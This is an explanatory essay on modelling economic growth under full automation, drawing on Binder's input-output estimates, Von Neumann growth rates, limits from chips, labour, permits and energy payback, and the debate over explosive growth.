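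Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a much higher number by comparing the weight of cars and robots. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 135 billion kg in total, while a robot weighs about 80 kg. If conversion wasted half their capacity, car factories could make close to a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. This is a fair estimate of how much metal the car industry can shape. But a billion robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present output, and expanding gear production that much would be a far bigger change than converting the car factories.

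Even building 10 million humanoid robots a year would change the labour supply slowly at first. If each robot worked 140 hours a week and did as much per hour as a person, a year's production would replace about 35 million full-time workers, or 1% of the world's workforce.

### How much of a project's time labour explains

The table compares the work builders do on site with the total time a project takes. The solar farm's construction time is a typical figure.

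| Project | Total time | Construction | What takes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mine | 15.7 years | 2.3 years | Exploration, studies, permits, finance |
| American solar farm | About 5 years | About 1 year | Grid connection, permits, contracts |
| TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | Installing and testing tools |
| Gas power station with a new large turbine | 3 years or more | Mostly during the wait for the turbine | The turbine maker's backlog |

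If labour limits a share s of a project's time, and robots do that part k times as fast, the time left is

1 − s + s/k

of the original. Construction is about 15% of the time it takes to open a mine, so robots that built ten times as fast would shorten the average from 15.7 years to 13.6. In the earlier example of a plant that takes 20 months, with four months of hardening, drying and testing, labour limits 80% of the time. The same robots would finish that plant in under six months. The second result matters more for the growth rate, because only construction has to be repeated for every doubling.

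These calculations include only on-site labour. AI able to do all human work would also replace the geologists, engineers and officials whose work takes up part of the years before construction. The rest of that time goes on waiting for money, a court or a vote, and consent can take years even when the paperwork is quick. Nobody has measured how much of the time is work and how much is waiting.

China gives a rough idea of how much plentiful labour speeds up construction. Car plants take about half as long to build there as in the West, but Chinese builders also have suppliers nearby and get permits quickly, so labour probably explains only part of the difference.

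Labour also accounts for some of the wait for equipment. A robot that handled flexible wire well could help wind transformer coils, for example. But robots only managed to tie a knot in XDOF's tests in November 2026, so coil winding may be some way off. Adding robots to the few mills that make electrical steel would not increase their furnace capacity.

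## Models of an economy whose machines build more machines

If robots did all the work, including making more robots, growth would depend on how fast the whole collection of mines, mills, power stations and factories could copy itself. Economists can estimate that speed from government records of what each industry buys and what equipment it owns.

### A recipe for every industry

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how many cents of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He was off by a couple of percentage points. This is encouraging, but full automation would change an economy much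 more than five years of ordinary growth.

The table covers only what industries buy and use up within the year. A steel mill burns coal every day but keeps its furnace for decades, so calculating growth requires a second table of the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Making a tonne of steel a year takes one machine, and making one machine a year takes half a machine and half a tonne of steel. Machines never wear out, ore and energy are free, and no workers are needed.

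If 50 of an economy's 100 machines make steel, they produce 50 tonnes a year. The other 50 can use that steel to make 100 machines a year, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 100% a year. Because new machines start work at once, this growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in 0.69 years, or just over eight months.

Any other split is slower. If 60 machines make steel and 40 make machines, the economy produces machines at a rate of only 80 a year and has steel left over. If 40 make steel and 60 make machines, there is only enough steel for 80 machines a year.

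In symbols, let s be the yearly output of steel, m the yearly output of machines and g the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, and the new machines must equal g times the stock:

s = 0.5 × m

m = g × (1 × s + 0.5 × m)

Putting the first equation into the second gives m = g × m, so g is 1.

Now suppose each yearly tonne of steel takes two machines instead of one. The second equation becomes m = g × 1.5 × m, and the growth rate falls to 0.67, a doubling time of just over a year. Steel needs twice as many machines, but growth slows by only a third, because steelmaking held just half of the machines to begin with. If an activity holds a share w of the economy's capital and comes to need k times as much, the growth rate becomes roughly

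g / (1 + w × (k − 1))

This rule explains most of the results for real economies. In the small example, if a tenth of the machines wore out every year, both growth rates would be 0.1 lower.

### Von Neumann's result

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945) solved the problem for any number of goods and production methods in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, based on work he first presented at Princeton in 1932. He proved that such an economy has exactly one equilibrium growth rate, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate. This rate equals the interest rate and is the fastest that the economy's production methods allow.

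For a real input-output table, the equation is

x = A x + D x + g B x

where x lists the output of every industry. A contains the recipes, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. A computer searches for the mix of industries that lets every one of them grow at the same rate g. In the small example, that mix had half of the machines making steel.

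Von Neumann assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life, and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. The last assumption was untrue of labour in 1932. Full automation would make it true of labour but not of land or ore, so the Von Neumann rate can't show when growth would reach a ceiling.

Fixed recipes mean that no input can replace another, so the elasticity of substitution is zero. Under that condition, a factor in truly fixed supply would stop growth almost immediately. Growth continues in these models only because the economy can produce more of every input.

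### Binder's estimate for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder applied this equation to 398 American sectors using tables for 2017, the most recent at this level of detail. The capital totals about $34 trillion, made up of about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures, plus public roads, water systems and power utilities.

Binder then replaced every worker in the model with machines. A robot body costs $30,000 and runs nearly around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. Replacing a dollar of yearly pay for physical work therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Every worker's replacement also needs computing. Binder assumes that 10^15 calculations per second can match a human brain, the central estimate in a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. On that basis, $425,000 of data center capital replaces about 130 workers,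 or 5 cents of capital per dollar of yearly pay.

The growth rate also depends on how hard factories run their equipment. "Full production" means running at capacity within existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column of the table assumes no stops at all. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full production | Emergency | All 168 hours a week |
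|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These are continuous rates, so at 0.59 output grows 80% in a year and doubles in 14 months. At 0.95 it doubles in 9 months. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but hot equipment would still have to cool. If factories kept their present hours, doubling would take about 18 months.

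In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would account for only 1.4% of output and data centers for 0.5%. The American economy would need several years to change its mix of industries that much, and it would grow more slowly until then.

Robots and computing matter more to the result than those small shares suggest. In Part 1, a tenfold increase in their cost lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Binder nevertheless writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain goes up to about 100 times the central estimate. At the top of that range, replacing the work for which American employees earned roughly $10 trillion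 in 2017 would take about $50 trillion of data centers, more than all the other capital in the model.

As a check, Binder made a simpler calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming free labour and current working hours. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were unreliable, the rates averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. American industry is therefore not a special case. However, all the countries use similar accounting methods, so an error in measuring capital could affect every result.

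### Why costly metal hardly matters and costly energy does

The table below shows the emergency growth rate when one kind of mining needs more capital per unit of output. The starting rate is 0.788, which doesn't account for delays and consumption.

| Type of mining | Twice the capital | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.643 |
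| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.706 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.233 |

The rule from the two-industry example explains the first row. The results imply that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines hold about a quarter of one percent of the capital, so a 20-fold increase in the capital they need per tonne would slow growth by only 5%. The likely increases are far smaller. Copper mining, for example, may need about twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times larger. Binder estimates that higher prices for all metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

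An input with a small share of income can still matter a great deal if it is fixed and hard to replace. A small share is more reassuring here because extra capital produces extra metal, but not if mines can't expand at any reasonable cost. Northey, Walsh and colleagues estimate that all known copper deposits could support at most three times present output, and the model doesn't include a limit of this kind.

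Oil and gas start with about 8% of the capital, so their costs matter much more. Binder also modelled an economy without fossil fuels, in which one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel because electric motors waste less energy. Demand for electricity rises by 42%. At costs projected for 2030, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage.

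Electrification slows growth because it requires more of the money up front. A solar farm's owner pays for nearly everything before the farm produces any power, while a gas power station's owner buys most of the fuel as the station runs. Paying earlier is a modest disadvantage at an interest rate of 5%, but a much larger one in an economy that doubles every year, because the same money could have built a factory that built another factory.

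Even these rates are probably optimistic. The emergency case requires factories to run through the night, and four hours of batteries won't keep them running that long. Nuclear reactors have taken between three and 17 years to build, far longer than any delay in Binder's main estimate.

The range of 0.59 to 0.95 therefore depends on continued use of fossil fuels. Binder doubles mining capital to account for both poorer ore and the switch to cleaner power, but this lowers the emergency rate only to 0.70, far above the 0.45 for solar. Adding the same construction delays to the solar case gives roughly 0.40, a doubling time of about 21 months.

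### How delays reduce the growth rate

Suppose each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, and that new capital starts working T years after its owners pay for it. The capital that enters service today then comes from the output of T years ago:

dK/dt = r × K(t − T)

If capital K grows in proportion to e^(gt), the left side is g × e^(gt) and the right side is r × e^(g(t − T)). Dividing both by e^(gt) gives

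g = r × e^(−gT)

This is the earlier equation for construction delays, with r in place of g₀ and T in place of L. The growth rate appears on both sides because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. The equation can be solved by trial and error. With r = 1 and T = 2, a guess of 0.43 gives e^(−0.86), or 0.42, so the growth rate is very close to 0.43.

| Delay T | Growth rate if r = 1 | Doubling time | Growth rate if r = 2 | Doubling time |
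|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 months | 2 | 4 months |
| 0.5 years | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.13 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 15 years | 0.13 | 5.2 years | 0.17 | 4.2 years |

Mineral deposits take close to 15 years, on average, to go from discovery to first production. But the last row would apply only if everything in the economy took that long and owners paid the full cost at the start. Better machines also help less when delays are long. Doubling r raises the growth rate by 61% with a delay of half a year, but by only 24% with a delay of 15 years.

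For the full model, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction, which only the faster car plants and data centers achieve today. Suppose the average delays were instead half a year for equipment and two years for structures, which corresponds to about four years of construction. The emergency rate before costlier mining would then fall from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time to 18 months.

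### Growth when people consume part of the output

A growth rate that leaves nothing for people to enjoy is only a benchmark. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* shows that in a version of the model where owners spend some of their profits, growth equals the profit rate times the share of profits they save. If they save half, growth is half the profit rate.

Binder estimates saving with a formula that economists use for the best balance between present and future consumption:

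g = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Setting ρ to 0.10 and θ to 1.5 reproduces the last row of Binder's results, in which owners reinvest a little over half of output after replacing worn-out capital. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

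Competition between countries might push saving higher. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting all of it. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would have a strong reason to save, though its citizens might not want to save as much.

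Consumption can determine whether growth is explosive. With present working hours, the final rate of 0.23 equals 26% a year, just below the 30% threshold. Binder says that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. This implies a doubling time of ten months with full reinvestment, so it appears to leave out construction delays and costlier mining. Including them gives a doubling time of a little over two years.

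### Older methods and shorter-lived equipment

Binder's first calculation keeps the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. Later in the series, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if owners chose methods suited to cheap robots and very high returns on capital. The central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which would double the economy every four to eight months.

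The most certain saving is to stop building things that only human workers need. Without offices and services such as payroll, the rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88. (These figures use more detailed construction delays and leave out costlier mining and consumption.)

Shorter-lived equipment could also speed growth. If an economy doubled every year, its output would grow about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of its working life. The owner of a cheaper machine that wore out sooner could immediately put the savings into another machine. The possible savings are uncertain because Binder's limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become came from the AI model Claude and were not based on measurements.

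If robots made labour cheap, older production methods might also speed up growth. The Von Neumann rate of the American economy, calculated with free labour, has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines. This raised output per worker, but also the capital needed for each unit of output. With cheap labour, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and less machinery could be a better investment than a modern one.

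Binder tested this by letting a computer choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products similar enough to compare. The rate reached 1.12 when he used only goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes, and left out offices. It reached 1.69 to 1.84 with all 97 products and the other changes. The lower figure is more credible because a tonne of steel has changed less since 1947 than most machinery has. Even so, modern products may need purer or more uniform steel than an old mill could make. Labour-intensive methods also need more robots, so they lose much of their advantage if robots cost far more than $30,000.

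### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar reached a doubling time of about one year without an input-output table. They started with 2022 figures for American manufacturers, which added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the capital stock would double in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar think the gain from running factories day and night would slightly outweigh the cost of labour. They then suppose that expert AI management could shorten the doubling time from two years by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. That factor is a judgement about how much better AI would run a factory. The two-year figure is too long for an economy that reinvests continuously, because new factories would help build the next ones. With compounding, the same figures give a doubling time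 of about 17 months before accounting for wear.

The calculation also leaves out capital in other industries. Manufacturers' value added excludes the electricity and ore they buy, but an economy that copied itself would have to build power stations and mines too. Binder's equation is the better method because it includes them.

Their second estimate starts with how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But that price depends on the manufacturer spreading the cost of its factory over many years. If the robot population doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover far more new factory space. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate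 to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They put less weight on this method.

A figure of one year overstates their confidence. They conclude in their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", rather than months or decades. Their agreement with Binder is also not independent confirmation, because both studies take American capital data from the same agency, and they credit the first method to suggestions from Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project.

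Growth theory supports the general conclusion, though not the particular number. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even if research were not automated.

### How far to trust the numbers

Inputs can be measured in dollars because the calculated growth rate does not depend on their prices. If the price of steel were ten times higher, every entry for steel would change in proportion. But dollar figures are misleading when one sector sells different goods to different buyers. A dollar of "electronics" might buy part of a toy or part of a machine tool, and both appear in the table as the same product.

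Averages can also hide expensive equipment. Binder has recipes for 398 sectors but takes capital per dollar of output from only about 70 broader industries, so a chip factory gets the same ratio as a company that only assembles finished electronics. More detail doesn't always lower the estimate, though. The American rate was 0.54 with 45 sectors and 0.61 with 398, although the two calculations also used different capital data.

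A more serious problem is that the capital figures subtract wear. A truck halfway through its life may count as half a truck, even if it still carries a full load. Nearly all the trucks in a fast-growing economy would be new, so moving the same amount of ore could take more capital than the tables imply. If American equipment and buildings still worked as well as new despite having lost 40% of their value on average, new capacity would cost 1.67 times as much as in the model. New equipment would need little replacement at first, which would offset part of the extra cost, but the emergency rate after delays would still fall from 0.59 to about 0.4. This is an extreme case, since some old equipment does work less well.

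Scarce parts are the hardest thing to see in a table of industries. The model has no separate entry for precision reducers or the mirrors in lithography machines, and assumes that their output grows with everything else. If such a part needs only a little more capital, growth hardly changes, but a long delay can slow it considerably. Suppose a part makes up 1% of the economy's capital, but its makers have to pay for it ten years before anyone can use it. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy would be about 365 times larger in ten years, so they would have to start work on about 365 times as many parts as the economy currently installs. This would tie up so much capital that the growth rate would fall to about 0.39. With a two-year delay, it would fall only to 0.58.

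These rates all assume that machines can do every job in the industries that the growing economy needs. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost other jobs could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years. The argument works less well for a skilled job such as winding transformer coils, which most people could not learn quickly.

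The calculations also don't estimate how likely full automation is, or whether owners would reinvest enough. Vasco Grilo, reposting the interview by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

Binder claims that no combination of resource limits and construction delays could bring growth back down to what most economists expect. The model supports this if full automation arrives, but explosive growth is less certain. If factories keep their present hours, robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate, and the other adjustments (including consumption) apply as before, the growth rate is about 0.12, or 13% a year. That is four times the recent growth of the world economy but less than half the threshold for explosive growth.

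## Getting there from today's economy

The growth rate calculated from input-output tables is for an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's rich economies mostly serve consumers and have few of the machines that make other machines.

In the two-industry example, half the machines made steel, half made machines, and the economy doubled every eight months. Now suppose that only four of its 100 machines make steel or machines, two in each industry, while the other 96 make consumer goods and can't switch. At first the economy adds only 4% more machines a year. If owners put every new machine into steel and machine-making, the total after t years is 96 + 4e^t. It reaches 200 after 3.3 years, 400 after another 1.1 years and 800 ten months later.

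Starting with little investment costs less time than one might expect. In the simple model from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, total output doubles after

t = ln(1 + g × k/f) / g

years. Here f is the share of national output that investors put into the automated sector, g is the sector's growth rate and k is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, cutting f from 13% to 0.1% postpones the doubling by eight years but doesn't change the later growth rate.

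### Binder's model of the transition

Binder's fuller model follows 71 American sectors, because the version with 398 took too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much to add. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, and the planner can build only with what other uses leave over:

new capital ≤ output − inputs − replacement − consumption

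Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels. The planner aims for the fastest-growing mix of industries, but a different long-term goal would hardly change the plan. A planner whose final goal was to produce shoes would still do best to build up machinery and metals first and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by taking the motorway most of the way.

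Machinery and metal production double within months, since the United States now makes so little of both relative to what fast growth requires. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity, are the slowest of the key sectors to grow because they are already large and power stations require a lot of capital. Every industry needs energy, so Binder treats utilities output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

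| Years until utilities output reaches | Free labour, present hours | Robots and computing at central costs, present hours | Same costs, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times are for an economy in which new capital starts producing immediately and people consume no more than they do now. The next table adds construction lags and a limit on saving, with factories running day and night.

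| Average lag | First doubling, half of output saved | Second doubling | First doubling, 30% saved | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic, which puts the first doubling at roughly four to five years. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

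The estimate of four to five years is optimistic about construction, because it again assumes that builders finish everything in about a year. Two years is closer to the record for steel mills and mines, and would put the first doubling at about six to seven years.

The model also starts with full automation in place and investors ready to act. But in the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers, so factories could begin expanding before capable robots exist.

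### Why scrapping old capital helps little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in houses, shops and offices that a fast-growing industrial economy wouldn't need. Binder let the planner demolish this capital and reuse its parts. Even with unrealistically high recovery rates, this sped up the first doubling of utilities output by only a few months.

Most of the capital is in use, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. A demolished house also provides little that could be used to build a power station. Scrapped cars could supply an automated sector with copper for several years, but not with generators.

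Binder also let consumers postpone buying durable goods such as cars, which had a negligible effect because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption in the model. That share looks low, since durable goods account for about a tenth of American consumer spending, although this figure includes imports and retailers' margins. Converted car plants made a big difference to weapons production in the Second World War, and they could do the same for robots. They would help less with electricity, because a car plant can't be turned into a power station.

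### Advanced chips

A model with 71 sectors groups advanced chips with other electronics, so it could fail to show a shortage of chips alone. Binder doubts that chips would hold the economy back, since making them takes only a small part of its capital, but has not studied them separately.

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed and has capable humanoid robots. The engineer estimates that growth in advanced chip output would rise only from 14% a year to 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. Engineers would still have to run real wafers to find the causes of defects, and ASML would still need four to five months to assemble each EUV machine. Robots would add little inside a fab because people there now do little except maintenance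 and repairs.

The engineer admits the growth figures are a guess. The figures also cover too short a period to show what automation could do, since TSMC took 32 months to build its Kumamoto fab and start production there. The essay treats robots mainly as technicians in fabs and barely considers them as builders of new factories for mirrors and lithography machines. The engineer would reconsider if, within two years, ASML reached 200 EUV machines a year, about four times its 2025 sales.

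Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, argue that a shortage of skilled workers limits chip production. They think new chips are unlikely to provide more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That is a very loose limit for an automated economy. If 10^15 calculations per second match a human brain, 10^36 would equal about 30 trillion years of human thought. AI that could do the skilled workers' jobs would also ease the shortage.

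The number of chips needed for automation depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At Binder's central estimate, a server with eight processors replaces about 130 people, so replacing the whole American workforce would take around 10 million processors. Nvidia alone sells millions a year. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as the top of Carlsmith's range for matching the human brain, the total would be about a billion processors, and the supply of chips could delay full automation for many years.

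Long lead times for chips matter less once growth is under way. If chips and the factories behind them make up 1% of the economy's capital, having to pay for them five years in advance would lower Binder's growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.52 and lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to 16. The first few years would be harder, because nobody would have started building chip factories five years earlier. In the meantime, factories could use older types of chip for many jobs.

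### Work that machines can't do

Even with enough chips and robots, people might still have to do some essential jobs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model output as a combination of tasks that are all necessary. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

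(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If cognitive work accounts for a third of costs, making all of it infinitely productive raises output by less than 20%. If it accounts for 95% of costs, output rises 3.6-fold.

Binder's argument gives a much larger increase in production, 20-fold, when people must still do one task in 20. The main difference is that Binder moves workers who lose other jobs into the remaining task, while Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves them out. If people originally did every task and 95% of them could switch, each remaining task would have 20 times as many workers, and output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

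Neither of those figures fits today's economy, though. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. If 5% of all tasks could never be automated, that would be about a quarter of what people still do, so fewer workers would be available to help with those tasks. With their parameters, output could then rise about 8.5-fold, enough for eight years of growth at 30% a year. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at their work, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

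Growth is slower in their simulations because automation takes decades. If AI continues past trends in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. These results depend heavily on their estimates of past automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

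Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once the weak links no longer depend on human labour. The author expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy among the remaining limits. Recent progress in robotics makes Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation look too pessimistic, but robots that succeed in half their attempts can't yet replace an electrician.

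History gives some support to the weak-links view. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI would cause explosive growth. Clancy, an economist, pointed out that machines have freed workers to do other jobs for more than a century, yet American growth has stayed near 2% a year. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each took over a narrow set of tasks, while AI could take over many at once. That is a good reason to expect faster growth, but the tasks that AI can't do could still limit it.

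Physical work is the most likely source of such tasks. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AI can do every essential task, given enough computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adapts this model by making physical tasks much harder to automate than cognitive ones. One example assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that total computing grows about 22% a year. Under these assumptions, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years.

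Both assumptions are pessimistic. The published estimates that Bara cites imply a gap of 100-fold to 10 million-fold, and the example uses the top of that range. The example also requires nearly 300 times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole human brain, which already controls a pair of hands. If the gap were 10,000-fold and computing doubled every year, the wait would be about 17 years.

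Bara also considers an essential physical task that machines can never do. Workers then keep a fixed share of income for ever, but output in the example still grows half as fast as computing. This is because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work to 1. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the same task would eventually slow growth to the pace of human improvement.

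### What a planner knows and companies don't

Binder's planner knows on the first day how much electricity and steel the economy will need five years later, but companies have to guess. They lose money if they build too much, as turbine makers have done twice. A foundry may also wait for a turbine maker's order while the turbine maker waits for its own customers to commit.

Binder expects the boom to begin with investors outbidding other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would reopen and hire more people. Companies could tell from high prices what was scarce, but not how long the scarcity would last. High prices would also hurt households, which would compete with investors for cars and building work. The planner in the model guarantees everyone today's level of consumption, but in a market some people would have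 to consume less.

Very high profits would make it less risky to build factories before future demand is certain. The $500 million turbine factory in the earlier example needed strong demand to last seven years. If it earned $400 million a year instead of $100 million, demand would have to last only a little over three years. Governments could also reduce the risk by guaranteeing purchases, as they did in wartime. Hesitation would lower the growth rate if it recurred before every doubling, rather than only delaying growth once.

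### Permits and public opposition

Residents have already stopped or delayed many data centers, and an economy that doubled every year would need far more sites. Clancy expects democratic governments to be slow to change existing rules on planning, environmental review and professional licences.

Binder replies that the most permissive places would build first. If one American state banned the robots, investors would go to another, and if the United States refused them, China might accept them. This argument is powerful because doubling is so fast. A country with 1% of world output that doubled every year would overtake the rest of the world in less than seven years if the others stood still. Indonesia's nickel boom shows the same pattern on a small scale, since it took place on terms that other governments might not have allowed.

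But at first, a permissive country would still need EUV machines from one Dutch company, turbine blades from a few foundries, and ore from countries with deposits. Governments that opposed the boom could restrict those exports, and building replacements at home would take years. Stopping growth permanently would be much harder, since every country with enough industry would have to keep refusing.

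Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is reasonable for predicting a date, but a few extra years could matter a great deal to a government deciding how to prepare.

### Delays and lasting limits

| Obstacle | Likely effect | What would make it a lasting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few machines that make machines | Delay of several years | Nothing, since growth itself removes it |
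| Advanced chips | Delay, then slightly slower growth | Suppliers that cannot expand at any price |
| Tasks that robots can't do yet | Delay of years or decades | An essential task that machines can never do and nothing can replace |
| Companies' uncertainty | Delay, or slower growth if it recurs | Owners who stop reinvesting |
| Permits and opposition | Delay that varies by country | A ban that all industrial countries keep enforcing |

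Clancy mainly argues that such obstacles add up. No single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but each would slow some part of the economy, and the slow parts would come to account for most spending. Waiting adds to the problem, because crops need time to grow and engineers must build rockets before they can learn from failures. Besiroglu thinks a richer economy could save time by launching tens or hundreds of test rockets at once, although each would still take time to build.

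Besiroglu says a resource shortage can limit growth only if the economy depends on the resource, even advanced technology would struggle to replace it, and producers can't increase its supply about tenfold. Copper may meet the first condition and the third, since known deposits could support at most about three times present output, but aluminium can replace it in many uses. However, this test doesn't account for delays in expanding supply. A metal whose supply took 20 years to grow tenfold would not meet the third condition, but it could still hold back an economy that would otherwise double every year.

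Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming AI could do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

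## Engineering estimates of the fastest possible self-reproduction

The growth rates calculated so far come from production methods that companies have used. A system that engineers designed to copy itself quickly might grow much faster. In a later part of the same series, Binder calculates the possible improvement for energy, which every industry needs.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, it repays itself in ten days. Even if materials, labour and machines cost nothing, the panels can't multiply faster than their own output allows:

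g ≤ 1 / payback time

A payback time of ten days limits the continuous growth rate to 0.1 a day. At that rate, the number of panels doubles in 0.69 × 10 days, or about a week.

Ordinary silicon solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder similarly calculated how long whole American industries would take to replace themselves, assuming that robots do the work and factories run day and night. The steel industry could make enough steel to do so in about 19 days, and machine-tool makers could make enough machine tools in 29 days. For electricity from present-day solar farms, the figure is 19 months. An economy that ran on such farms would double in about 17 months at best, or five and a half months if energy were free.

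### A solar grid built to last one year

More efficient smelting wouldn't shorten the payback time much, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy for turning ore into metal. Binder therefore saves energy mainly by using less material.

The proposed panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each half a micrometre thick. A square metre delivers about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Making the film alone takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which it generates in 1.2 days.

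The rest of the system takes longer. The table covers a grid that sends power 1,000 km and stores it for use at night in batteries made mostly of iron ore.

| Part of the system | Days to repay its energy, present processes | Days at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.4 | 3.4 |

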